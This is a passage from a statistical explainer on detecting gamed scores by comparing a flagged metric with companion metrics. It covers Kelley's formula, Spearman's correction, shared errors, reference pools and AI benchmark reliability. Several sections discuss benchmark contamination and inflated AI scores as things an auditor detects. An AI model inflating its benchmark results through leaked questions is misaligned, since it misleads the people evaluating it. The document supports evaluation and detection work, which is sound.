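The companion predicts a flagged score of 0.5612 × 0 = 0, so the estimate is 0.708 × 3 + 0.292 × 0 = +2.12. The weight 0.708 is the reliability of the flagged metric among honest units with the same companion score. Within that group, true flagged scores have a variance of 0.485 and flagged scores have a variance of 0.685, and 0.485 / 0.685 = 0.708. The formula is therefore Kelley's estimate with that group as the reference group.

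The same result comes from starting at +2.40 and adjusting for the surprise in the companion score:

2.40 + 0.164 × (0 − 1.68) = 2.12

The multiplier 0.164 is the weight on the companion's prediction (0.292) times the correlation (0.5612). A companion score of +1.68 would leave the estimate at +2.40, because +1.68 is what an honest unit at +3 should average on the companion metric. A companion score of +3 would raise the estimate to +2.62.

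The adjustment is small because the flagged score is much more direct evidence about its own true score than the companion is. The flagged score alone accounts for 80% of the variance in true flagged scores, while the companion alone accounts for 39%. Much of the companion's information is already in the flagged score, so the two together account for only 82%. Adding the companion lowers the standard deviation of the true score around the estimate from 0.40 to 0.38.

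These figures hold only for honest units. Gaming could produce the same two scores in a school whose pupils know little mathematics, so the small fall from 2.40 to 2.12 is not evidence that the flagged score is sound.

Companion metrics help more when the direct score is less reliable. Sinharay and colleagues report results for a licensing test for elementary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Adding the total score to the mathematics score raised the share of true variance explained from 85% to 87%. For the less reliable social studies score, the share rose from 67% to 79%.

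Their worked example is an imaginary candidate, Mary D. Poppins, who scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4. Kelley's formula gives an estimate of 13.1 for her true mathematics score. Her total of 75 is close to the average of 78.6, and alone it gives an estimate of 18.3 for mathematics. Combining the two gives 14.4, much closer to the estimate from the mathematics score. The total includes the mathematics questions, so the errors in the two scores are not independent, and the weights have to allow for that. An auditor who uses an overall score as a companion has the same problem and cannot use the one-companion formula above.

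The same data show how the gap between two scores shrinks on a repeat test. Sinharay and colleagues split the questions into three short forms, each with 10 mathematics and 10 science questions of similar difficulty. On the first form, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, which looks like a clear strength and a clear weakness. On the second form, the same people averaged 7.2 in mathematics and 5.6 in science. The gap fell from 4 marks to 1.6, and 0.8 of the remaining 1.6 marks is the difference between the two subjects' averages among all candidates, 6.5 and 5.7.

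Their science scores rose further than Kelley's formula alone predicts. The correlation between science scores on the two forms was 0.42, so people who scored 4 should average about 5.0 when retested. This group averaged 5.6, probably because they were also good at mathematics, and people who are good at mathematics tend to know more science than a single low score suggests.

Haberman and Qian applied their approach to essay marking. They proposed combining a human rater's score with computer-extracted features of the essay that might help predict the score the rater would give on average. *Application of Best Linear Prediction and Penalized Best Linear Prediction* (Haberman, 2020) applies the approach to operational tests, including the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the GRE, a graduate school admission test.

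## Correcting correlations for measurement error

Measurement error lowers the correlation between two metrics. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this, also known as disattenuation, which runs the attenuation formula backwards:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

In the running example, this is 0.5612 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.5612 / 0.7483 = 0.75.

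The correction can reconcile results that seem to conflict. In *Theory Testing and Measurement Error* (1999), Schmidt and Hunter imagine two researchers who each test 3,000 people for perceptual speed and general mental ability. One uses tests with reliabilities of 0.90 and finds a correlation of 0.45. The other uses shorter tests with reliabilities of 0.60 and finds 0.30. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap, but both results give a corrected correlation of 0.50. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) found the same pattern in real data by repeatedly drawing subsamples of people's responses to the same tasks. The less reliable subsamples gave lower correlations on average.

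### Which correlation to use

The right correlation depends on what the auditor wants to know.

| Question | Correlation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| What companion score should an honest unit get? | Observed | 0.56 |
| What is its true companion level? | Observed / √(reliability of y) | 0.67 |
| Do the two metrics measure the same thing? | Observed / √(reliability of x × reliability of y) | 0.75 |

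The middle row corrects only for the companion's error, because the auditor still has only the observed flagged score. For a school at +3, it gives the same true companion level as before, +2.01. Personnel psychologists make the same correction to estimate what Oswald and Converse call operational validity. An employer has to choose applicants with an imperfect test, but wants to know how well the test predicts job performance itself rather than a supervisor's noisy rating of it.

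The double correction estimates the correlation between two error-free scores, which no auditor can observe. It is useful for judging whether a companion metric is closely related to the flagged one.

### A companion with a different reliability

An auditor may also need to predict scores on a longer or shorter version of the companion test. If the new version measures the same true scores with independent errors,

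new correlation = old correlation × √(new reliability / old reliability)

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the new reliability. For a test n times as long, it is

n × old reliability / (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

This table applies both formulas to a school with x = +3.

| Companion test | Reliability | Correlation with x | Expected score | 95% range |
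|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.48 | −0.23 to 3.18 |
| Original | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 0.06 to 3.31 |
| Twice as long | 0.82 | 0.61 | 1.83 | 0.27 to 3.38 |
| Free of error | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.01 | 0.56 to 3.47 |

An average companion score is within the honest range on the short test but outside it on the other tests. On a common scale of marks, the predicted science mark is still 66.8 in every row.

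### How analysts estimate reliability

Spearman's formula needs the reliability of each measure, and what counts as error depends on how that reliability is estimated. Schmidt and Hunter distinguish four sources of error: momentary lapses of attention, passing states that last all day, such as a bad mood, a person's peculiar reactions to particular questions, and disagreement between markers.

| Method | Counts as error | Misses |
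|---|---|---|
| Same test on two days | Lapses, the day | Choice of questions |
| Split halves or coefficient alpha, from one sitting | Lapses, choice of questions | The day |
| Parallel forms on two days | Lapses, the day, choice of questions | Markers, unless they differ |
| Two markers for the same answers | Markers | Everything else |

To use split halves, an analyst correlates scores on two halves of a test, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions. This gives the reliability of a test half as long, so the analyst must apply the Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2. In the running example, the halves of the companion test would correlate at 0.54, which the formula raises to 0.70. An analyst who forgot this step for both metrics would get a corrected correlation of 0.94 instead of 0.75.

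Coefficient alpha uses all the questions at once. If the questions have equal variances, alpha is the Spearman–Brown formula applied to their average correlation, with n as the number of questions. Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.19 have an alpha of 0.70. Alpha can be too low if some questions reflect the true score better than others. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) cites a simulation in which a test with a true reliability of 0.70 could have an alpha in the mid-0.50s. Using that alpha in Spearman's formula would overcorrect the correlation.

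The opposite mistake is to use a reliability that misses some of the error. Schmidt and Hunter describe a personality test on which two markers' scores correlate at 0.70. If different markers scored parallel forms of the test taken on different days, the correlation might be 0.30 or less. Suppose the companion's reliability of 0.70 came from a single sitting, and day-to-day variation would reduce it to 0.60. The corrected correlation would then be 0.81 instead of 0.75. An auditor wants to know a school's general level rather than its level on one morning, so parallel forms on different days are usually the best choice. All these estimates also depend on how much the units in the sample differ.

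### Corrected values above 1

Corrected correlations sometimes exceed 1, although no true correlation can. Moss gives an example from 488 sixth-graders who completed two questionnaires about their self-image. The scores correlated at 0.57 and the reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation is 0.57 / √(0.56 × 0.55) = 1.03.

Sampling error alone can push a corrected correlation above 1. The observed correlation and both reliabilities are estimates, and overestimating the correlation or underestimating a reliability raises the result. Schmidt and Hunter point out that if two metrics measure exactly the same thing, about half of all corrected correlations will be above 1. The problem is worst when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* (2023) reports a simulation based on tasks that require people to suppress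 a habitual response. The true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* (1996), treats a corrected correlation above 1 as a sign that the errors are not random, and advises reporting it as 1.0. Errors shared by the two metrics or a reliability estimate that is too low can produce such values, but so can sampling error alone. An interval is more informative than 1.0 alone, which suggests that the metrics are interchangeable even though the data may be consistent with a much lower correlation.

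### Intervals for corrected correlations

Dividing a correlation by 0.7483 also divides its margin of error by 0.7483. If the running example's correlation came from 200 schools, its 95% interval would be about 0.47 to 0.66. The corrected interval would be 0.62 to 0.88, about a third wider.

This calculation, the Hunter–Schmidt interval, treats the reliabilities as known. Moss's 2019 method allows for error in the observed correlation and both reliabilities. For each possible true correlation, it finds the combination of these three values that would produce that correlation and is closest to the actual estimates. If the distance is too large for sampling error to explain, the method rejects that true correlation. The remaining values form the confidence set. For the self-image questionnaires, the set runs from 0.84 to 1, compared with 0.92 to 1 for the Hunter–Schmidt interval.

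Moss tested both methods in simulations with samples of 50 to 400. The Hunter–Schmidt intervals contained the true correlation only 82% of the time on average, instead of the intended 95%. The new sets contained it at least 97% of the time on average, so they are wider than necessary.

Seven years later, *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) introduced a simpler formula, which adds a term for the uncertainty in the reliabilities to the Hunter–Schmidt variance. If the running example's reliabilities came from only 50 schools each, and each test had five equivalent parts, the interval would widen from 0.62–0.88 to 0.60–0.90. In the paper's simulations, the Hunter–Schmidt interval did worst when the correlation came from a large sample and the reliabilities from a small one, because the extra data narrowed the interval without making the reliabilities more accurate. The new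 formula's intervals contained the true correlation close to 95% of the time with normal data, but only 87% to 92% of the time in some simulations with more extreme scores. Moss recommends the formula for analysts who have only published summaries. Those with the raw data can fit a model that estimates the reliabilities and the true correlation together.

An auditor who only wants to predict the companion's measured score can avoid this extra uncertainty by using the observed correlation, but that correlation still has to be accurate. The interval from 200 schools, 0.47 to 0.66, contains 0.547, the threshold above which the honest range excludes a companion score of 0. It would take about 9,000 schools to raise the interval's lower end above that threshold.

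### The dispute over correction

Psychologists have long disagreed about when to correct correlations for measurement error. Schumacker summarizes Paul Muchinsky's caution that correction improves neither the measures nor their power to predict, and is no substitute for precise measurement. Muchinsky also warned against using corrected correlations in ordinary significance tests or comparing them directly with uncorrected ones. He accepted, however, that correction helps show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated.

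Schmidt and Hunter argue that researchers should always correct correlations for measurement error when they test theories. An uncorrected correlation is too low on average, and repeating the study with the same tests will not fix that. Correction makes each estimate less precise, but averaging many studies can reduce random error. They also argue that correction is still necessary at a reliability of 0.70, which is commonly considered good enough to skip it. If both tests have that reliability, the observed correlation is 30% too low on average.

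Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. The double correction is necessary for a researcher who asks whether mathematical and scientific ability are related, but, as Muchinsky's caution about prediction implies, it does not help an auditor predict a school's science mark from its mathematics mark.

Schmidt and Hunter's case is weaker when researchers disagree about the reliability. Personnel researchers often use 0.52 for a single supervisor's rating of job performance. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014) argued that this value seems too low, and Walmsley and Seltzer (2014) and their co-authors defended it. Correcting for a reliability of 0.52 raises a correlation by 39%, but correcting for 0.70 raises it by only 20%. A study that reports a corrected correlation should therefore also report the observed correlation and the reliabilities used.

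### Errors that the two metrics share

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two metrics are unrelated. This assumption often fails when the metrics share a judge, a sample or a day. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, give laboratory examples. A mistake in preparing a sample can shift the readings for every substance in it in the same direction. Errors can also go in opposite directions, for example when software divides a fixed total between two overlapping signals and gives too much to one.

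Saccenti and colleagues derive the observed correlation for such cases. In terms of reliabilities, it is

true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y) + error correlation × √((1 − reliability of x) × (1 − reliability of y))

The second part can make the observed correlation higher than the true one, or even give it the opposite sign.

Suppose that the schools in the running example take both tests on the same morning. Illness or a noisy building site affects both results, so the errors have a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0. The observed correlation becomes

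0.5612 + 0.5 × √(0.20 × 0.30) = 0.5612 + 0.1225 = 0.684

Spearman's formula would turn this into 0.684 / 0.7483 = 0.91, although the true correlation is still 0.75. To get 0.75, the analyst must subtract 0.1225 from 0.684 before dividing.

The best prediction now depends on when the school takes the companion test. On the same morning as the mathematics test, an honest school at +3 should average 0.684 × 3 = +2.05 in science. On another day it should average +1.68, because the science score doesn't share the luck that helped in mathematics. An auditor might estimate the correlation from same-day tests and then, to be fairer, retest flagged schools in science on another day. For schools at +3, the auditor's 95% range would start at 0.62, and about 10% of honest schools would fall below it instead of the intended 2.5%.

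If schools give both tests on two different days, the analyst can avoid the problem by correlating mathematics scores from one day with science scores from the other. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* (2015), a study of yeast, combines all four correlations between two measurements of one variable and two of another. When same-day measurements share errors, only the two cross-day correlations are suitable.

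### Shared errors in A/B tests

Technology companies face this problem in A/B tests, where they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of customers and compare the results. Each experiment is a unit, and its score on a metric is the estimated effect of the new version. Two metrics measured on the same customers share sampling error. If one group happens to have more keen shoppers, both its clicks and its purchases will be higher even if the new version has no effect.

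Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, therefore advise analysts to separate the correlation between true effects from the correlation between errors before using one metric to improve the estimate of another. When two metrics have identical true effects, the second is as informative as a repeat of the first if their errors are unrelated, and adds nothing if their errors are identical. Deng and colleagues conclude that a second metric helps more when the errors are less correlated. This is a good guide for closely related metrics, but it doesn't always hold. For example, if the new version cannot affect the second metric but both metrics have the same error, the second measures that error exactly and the analyst can subtract it from the first.

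Randomly splitting an experiment's customers provides the separate measurements. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando and 69 candidate proxies, which are quick metrics that stand in for a slower or noisier main metric, in this case profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. Provenzano split each experiment's customers into two random halves and compared a proxy's effect in one half with the effect on profit in the other. The halves contain different people, so their sampling errors are independent. Provenzano applied Spearman's correction, treating the halves as repeat measurements. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.15 to 1.43, with 16 of the 69 above 1, so the analysis used only their ranking.

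Shared error makes proxies look much better than they are. Provenzano calculated what would happen if no new version had any effect and the company judged each one by whether the proxy had changed significantly. If both metrics were measured on the same customers, the main metric would still seem to move in the same direction as the typical proxy, by an average of 0.83 standard errors. The apparent effect would be almost zero if the two were measured on different customers.

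A test on real experiments gave a similar result. Provenzano ranked the proxies using half of the experiments and checked the ranking against how well decisions based on each proxy turned out in the other half. The rank correlation for the uncorrected ranking was 0.56 when each decision and its outcome came from the same customers, but only 0.25 when they came from different customers. An auditor who collects a new companion measurement should expect a similar kind of drop if the original metrics shared errors.

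Removing shared error is right for predicting a fresh score, but it can make a ranking of possible companion metrics worse. Provenzano illustrates this with two proxies. Proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the main metric and a shared-error covariance of 1.0, while proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The observed covariances are therefore 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error shrinks the gap to 0.2 but leaves the random error in each estimate as large as before, so ranking the two proxies as dependably as without the subtraction would take 16 times as many experiments.

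This happens only when the better proxies also tend to share more error with the main metric, as they did at Zalando. In simulations modelled on the company's 262 experiments, the uncorrected ranking put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for a ranking corrected for all the shared error. When Provenzano simulated data without shared error, the uncorrected ranking fell to 60%, while the corrected one was almost unchanged at 63%.

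## Choosing the reference population

A reliability or correlation estimated in one population may not hold in another, so an auditor has to decide which units belong in the reference population.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an extreme case involving LLM judges, which are language models that mark other models' answers. One judge's verdicts had a KR-20 (a version of coefficient alpha for right-or-wrong marks) of 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. The coefficient reflected the answers, so anyone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have learned almost nothing about the judge.

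### Range restriction

Statisticians call the effect of a narrower pool range restriction. Suppose the analyst keeps only units with flagged scores in a certain band, so that the standard deviation of x falls to a fraction u of its old value. Selecting on x changes neither the average companion score at each x nor the scatter around it. In the old standard units, the slope is still r and the residual variance is still 1 − r². The companion's variance becomes r²u² + 1 − r², which gives

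new correlation = r × u / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

If the old correlation is 0.73 and the spread halves, the new correlation is 0.365 / √(0.133 + 0.467) = 0.47.

Reliability can fall even faster. If the units become more alike but the test measures each one as imprecisely as before, the error variance stays at 1 − reliability while the observed variance falls to u²:

new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) / u²

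If the old reliability is 0.80 and the spread is halved, the new reliability is 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20. The true variance falls from 0.80 to 0.05, so most of the remaining variation between units is luck.

The two formulas assume different kinds of narrowing, so an analyst should not combine their results. The first assumes that units are selected by their observed flagged scores. The second assumes that the units' true scores are more alike, as they might be among the leading AI models, which lowers the correlation more. An increase of 1 in the true flagged score predicts an increase of 0.73/0.80 = 0.91 in the companion score, so the covariance falls to 0.91 × 0.05 = 0.046 and the companion's standard deviation to 0.61. The correlation is then 0.046 / (0.50 × 0.61) = 0.15, compared with 0.47 under the first formula.

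Under the first kind of narrowing, predictions in raw marks stay the same. If the spread in the running example halves around the same mean, the flagged school's +3 becomes +6 and the correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.32. The companion's standard deviation falls to 0.87 of its old value, so the predicted companion score in the old units is still 0.32 × 6 × 0.87 = 1.68. The prediction will be wrong if an analyst takes the score from one pool and the correlation from another. For example, a score of +3 and a correlation of 0.32 would give a prediction of only 0.96.

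### Correlations between AI benchmarks

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Here the units are models and the metrics are benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the correlations between benchmarks in its database. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI reports 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its account of the method, where the 0.68 and the 0.79 are also swapped.

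These are Spearman correlations, which compare the models' ranks rather than their scores. Epoch chose them because scores bunch together as models approach a benchmark's ceiling, so the relationship between two benchmarks is often curved. The prediction formula uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If two benchmarks were jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.73 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of 0.75, so the difference is small unless the relationship is strongly curved.

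The choice of models matters more. Epoch kept only benchmarks that share at least five models with every other benchmark in the set. With just five shared models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher 12% of the time. Epoch also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to look more correlated. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank Opus 4.5 higher. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from another benchmark's.

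### The reliability of AI benchmarks

A benchmark score contains at least two kinds of error. Run-to-run noise occurs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Question-sampling noise occurs because the benchmark uses one of many sets of questions that would have served equally well.

Run-to-run noise alone can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve configurations ten times on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The noise persisted at temperature 0, which should in theory remove randomness. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a single configuration on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, partly because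 an LLM judge rewrote its marking criteria for each run. With that much noise, scores in a pool of models with a standard deviation of 12 points would have a reliability of 1 − 5.4²/12² = 0.80, while scores in a pool with half that spread would have a reliability of 0.19.

An unusually hard sample of questions lowers every model's score, and subtracting the pool's mean removes this shared error. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If the errors were independent, it would be √2 times as large. About half of the error variance is therefore shared, and only the other half affects a model's position in the pool.

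*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate a reliability. The researchers gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models in March and April 2026, with five runs per problem, and estimated both kinds of noise for each model. The models' scores ranged from 30.9% to 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. The error variance averages 16.9 squared points, or 8.4 after removing the half that models share, so the reliability is 1 − 8.4/17.8² = 0.97.

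The top four models scored between 81.2% and 86.7%, with a standard deviation of only 2.5 points (a variance of 6.2). Their unshared error variance is 4.7, so the reliability is 1 − 4.7/6.2 = 0.24.

| Errors counted | All 16 models | Top four models |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise only | 0.997 | 0.84 |
| Both kinds, half shared | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Both kinds, none shared | 0.95 | Below 0 |

A negative value means the four scores are closer together than independent errors alone would usually leave them. The figure of 0.24 is rough because four models are too few to estimate the spread well. It still fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard, including those in the top three. If two benchmarks each had a reliability of 0.24 in such a pool, their observed correlation would be only 0.24 even if their true scores were perfectly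 correlated.

An auditor who wants to know about general ability should use the second row, since another benchmark will ask different questions. Rerunning the same questions does little to improve that row. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Wang is more optimistic about repetition because paired comparisons already cancel much of the question-sampling noise, and run-to-run noise is larger at the higher temperatures common in practice.

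Even the second row leaves out some error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and the choice of judge. Adding questions does not reduce this noise, and benchmark designers rarely measure it. The leaders are hardest to tell apart when scores are near the maximum. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes closely ranked recent models that each got at least 171 of 180 answers right and differed by a single answer.

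### The pool for a current frontier model

A pool that includes every model since 2019 has high reliability and high correlations, but much of both comes from the difference between old and new models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a similar problem with size. When researchers extract general abilities from the scores of a wide range of models, the main one largely reflects the number of parameters. An auditor already knows that a current frontier model is large and new, and needs to know whether to expect a model that beats its contemporaries on one benchmark to beat them on another.

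The range-restriction formula does not apply here, because it assumes selection on the flagged metric, and selection by release date changes both metrics at once. Suppose that a model's generation explains 70% of the variance on each of two benchmarks, and that the remaining 30% has a correlation of only 0.10 between them. The correlation across all models is then 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73, the same as Epoch's median. Within one generation, each benchmark's standard deviation is √0.30 = 0.55 of its value across all models. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.51, but the actual one is 0.10.

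The two pools give different baselines. Take a model that scores +3 on the flagged benchmark when its generation averages +1.5 on both:

| Reference population | Expected companion score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.73 × 3 = 2.19 | 0.85 to 3.53 |
| Same generation | 1.5 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 1.65 | 0.58 to 2.72 |

A companion score of 0.7 is suspicious by the first baseline but ordinary by the second. The second is the right baseline for asking how honest models of this generation behave.

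Real data suggest that the problem is serious. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used Epoch's data on models released before January 2025 to choose five benchmarks, then predicted later models' scores on the others. Measured against the older models' average, the predictions had an R² of 0.64. But the later models scored far higher on everything, so a method could get most of that R² just by predicting that new models are better. Measured against the later models' own average, R² was −0.96, which is worse than predicting that average for every new model. None of the methods tested had an R² above zero by this measure. The loss was smaller in a similar test on text-embedding models, which convert text into numbers for search and sorting, where R² by the same measure was 0.52.

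The best pool for a frontier model would therefore contain models of similar age and size, tested in the same way, but there may be only a dozen. One compromise is to keep older models but subtract each generation's average before calculating the correlation, or to add release date and size to the prediction. This uses more data but assumes that the relationship within a generation has stayed the same. Splitting the data by period tests that assumption. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of correlations among 56 benchmarks, includes a check for model era and drops benchmarks that do not rank models reliably.

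Estimating the error variance takes less data. An auditor can run a few models repeatedly to estimate it, then calculate the reliability from that estimate and the spread of scores in the narrow pool.

### Gamed scores in the reference population

The baseline is supposed to describe honest units, but some units in the reference population may have gamed the metric too. The effect on the baseline depends on which units gamed which metrics.

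If every unit raises its flagged score by the same amount, only the mean changes. Standardizing the scores removes that change, so no comparison within the pool can detect it. The baseline can only show that a unit differs from its peers.

When only some units game the flagged metric, they make each other harder to detect. Suppose a random 10% of the schools in the running example raise their mathematics scores by two standard deviations. The mean rises to 0.2 and the variance to 1 + 0.10 × 0.90 × 2² = 1.36, while the covariance with science stays at 0.5612. The slope falls to 0.5612/1.36 = 0.41. A school at +3 on the original scale now has an expected science score of 0.41 × (3 − 0.2) = 1.16, with a 95% range of −0.56 to 2.87. A science score of 0 is now well inside the range, whereas it was just outside the range without gaming.

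Gaming both metrics has the opposite effect. If the same 10% also raise their science scores by two standard deviations, the correlation rises to 0.68 and the range for a school at +3 becomes 0.42 to 3.78. About 6% of honest schools at +3 would then fall below the range and look suspicious, instead of 2.5%.

For AI models, the usual worry is contamination, where a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data. Smola simulated contamination to see whether it could mislead methods that choose a few benchmarks to represent the rest. The simulation used three datasets: 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU, 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, and 118 models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. In each dataset, Smola picked one benchmark and raised the scores of a random 10% or 30% of models by 0.1 or 0.2 of the benchmark's range, capped at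 the maximum score. Smola then re-estimated the correlations and repeated the selection, using 20 random draws for each of the four combinations of share and increase.

Two of the methods select benchmarks that predict the others well. In the strongest setting, with 30% of models' scores raised by 0.2, neither ever put the contaminated benchmark among its first five choices. On MMLU, contamination moved the benchmark from third to a median of 14th in one method's ranking. Random inflation weakens a benchmark's correlations with the others, so the benchmark predicts them less well. A method that selects benchmarks unlike those already chosen ranked the benchmark higher after contamination. On MMLU, it rose from 57th to a median of 10th, and on the text-embedding data it was among the first five choices in 90% of draws.

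The result is encouraging for an auditor who chooses companions by how well they predict other metrics, but the simulated contamination was random and affected only one benchmark. Training data that contain one leaked test may well contain others. Shared contamination can raise correlations, as in the schools example, and the auditor might then favour the contaminated benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits one scale of ability across many benchmarks, includes a useful check that varies the set of benchmarks according to whether AI companies optimize for them.

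Robust statistics such as the median and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) offer partial protection because they depend less on extreme values than the mean and standard deviation do. When 10% of schools gain two standard deviations, the median rises by 0.13 standard deviations, while the mean rises by 0.20. A spread based on the interquartile range is 11% too large, compared with 17% for the standard deviation. Robust methods work better against a few wild scores than against many moderately inflated ones. Deleting outliers can remove honest units with an unusual mix of strengths, which makes the honest range too narrow.

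Sometimes the reference population can be limited to models trained before a benchmark's questions existed, so that none of them can have learned the questions. These models are older, though, and the correlations between their scores may not apply to frontier models.

### Small pools and the flagged unit

The analyst should always exclude the flagged unit from the population used to set its baseline. Its influence is negligible in a large pool, but in a small one, including it can hide the discrepancy. With 19 honest schools that match the running example exactly, the expected companion score at +3 is 1.68. Adding the flagged school, with its scores of +3 and 0, lowers the correlation from 0.56 to 0.46 and the expected score to 1.08 on the original scale. This shrinks the gap between the school's expected and actual companion scores by more than a third.

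The flagged score shrinks too, because including the school raises both the mean and the standard deviation used to standardize it. No unit in a pool of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from a mean that includes it. For ten units the limit is 2.85, so a rule that flags scores above +3 would never flag anything. The auditor should leave out the unit under test and recalculate everything. To screen a whole pool, the auditor should repeat this for each unit. The auditor should also leave out close relatives of the unit under test. For example, two versions of one model may share the same leaked questions, so the second should not serve as evidence that the first is normal.

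Leaving units out makes a small pool smaller still, and correlations from few units are very imprecise. For an observed correlation of 0.73, with jointly normal scores, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Number of units | 95% interval for the correlation | Expected companion score at x = +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.43 to 0.98 | −1.3 to 2.9 |
| 12 | 0.27 to 0.92 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.57 to 0.84 | 1.7 to 2.5 |

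These intervals assume independent units, and several models from one company count for fewer than their number suggests.

Correlations from small pools are also sensitive to details of scoring. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares eight submissions that appear on two benchmarks for making software faster. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.45. Rescoring one benchmark's results in the style of the other, without changing the submissions' work, raised it to 0.76. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes in companies, found a rank correlation of 0.92 between 12 models' results on the benchmark and their results on real changes. Excluding two changes at US banks lowered it to 0.73.

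When a prediction combines several companion metrics, it depends on all the correlations among them, so errors accumulate. Smola used five benchmarks to predict the rest, and compared the accuracy implied by the estimated correlations with the accuracy on models left out of the estimate. On MMLU, which has complete scores for thousands of models, the implied R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920. On BenchPress, a collection of published results that covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks with about two-thirds of the scores missing, the implied R² was 0.756 and the actual R² was −0.085, so the average score would have been a better prediction. An auditor with sparse data should therefore test the baseline on known units left out of the estimate before applying it to the flagged unit.

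## Scoring the gap between predicted and observed companions

The example school's science score is 1.68 below its prediction. To judge whether that is a large gap, the auditor compares it with the gaps that honest schools usually have. The residual divergence score does this by dividing the residual by the standard deviation of honest units' residuals:

residual divergence score = (y − r × x) / √(1 − r²)

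In the running example, it is (0 − 1.684) / 0.828 = −2.03.

If the two metrics are jointly normal, the scores of honest units have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every value of x, so about 2% of honest units with x = +3 score −2.03 or lower. In a league table of 3,000 honest schools, about four will have x at +3 or above, and the chance that at least one of them has a gap this unusual is about 8%. The score measures how rare a gap is among honest units, not the probability of gaming.

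### The simple difference score

A more obvious method is to subtract one score from the other. Payne and Jones proposed a version of this in 1957, which Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe as a once-common way to assess patients with brain damage. In standard units, it is

simple difference score = (y − x) / √(2 − 2r)

The denominator is the standard deviation of y − x among honest units. The example school scores −3 / 0.937 = −3.20, and only about 0.07% of honest units score that low.

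Both percentages are correct, but they refer to different groups. The companion score is at least 3 below the flagged score in 0.07% of all honest units and in 2% of honest units with x = +3. The auditor is looking at this school because it scored +3, so the 2% figure is the relevant one.

Subtracting one score from the other does not account for regression to the mean. Honest schools at +3 average +1.68 on the companion metric, so their average difference is −1.32, which gives a simple difference score of −1.41. This table shows what happens if an auditor flags every unit below −1.96, a cut-off meant to flag 2.5% of honest units.

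| Flagged score, x | Average simple difference score | Honest units flagged by simple difference | Honest units flagged by residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.94 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| +1 | −0.47 | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| +2 | −0.94 | 12% | 2.5% |
| +3 | −1.41 | 26% | 2.5% |

The simple difference flags about the right share of units overall, but its false alarms are concentrated among high scorers, the units auditors examine most often.

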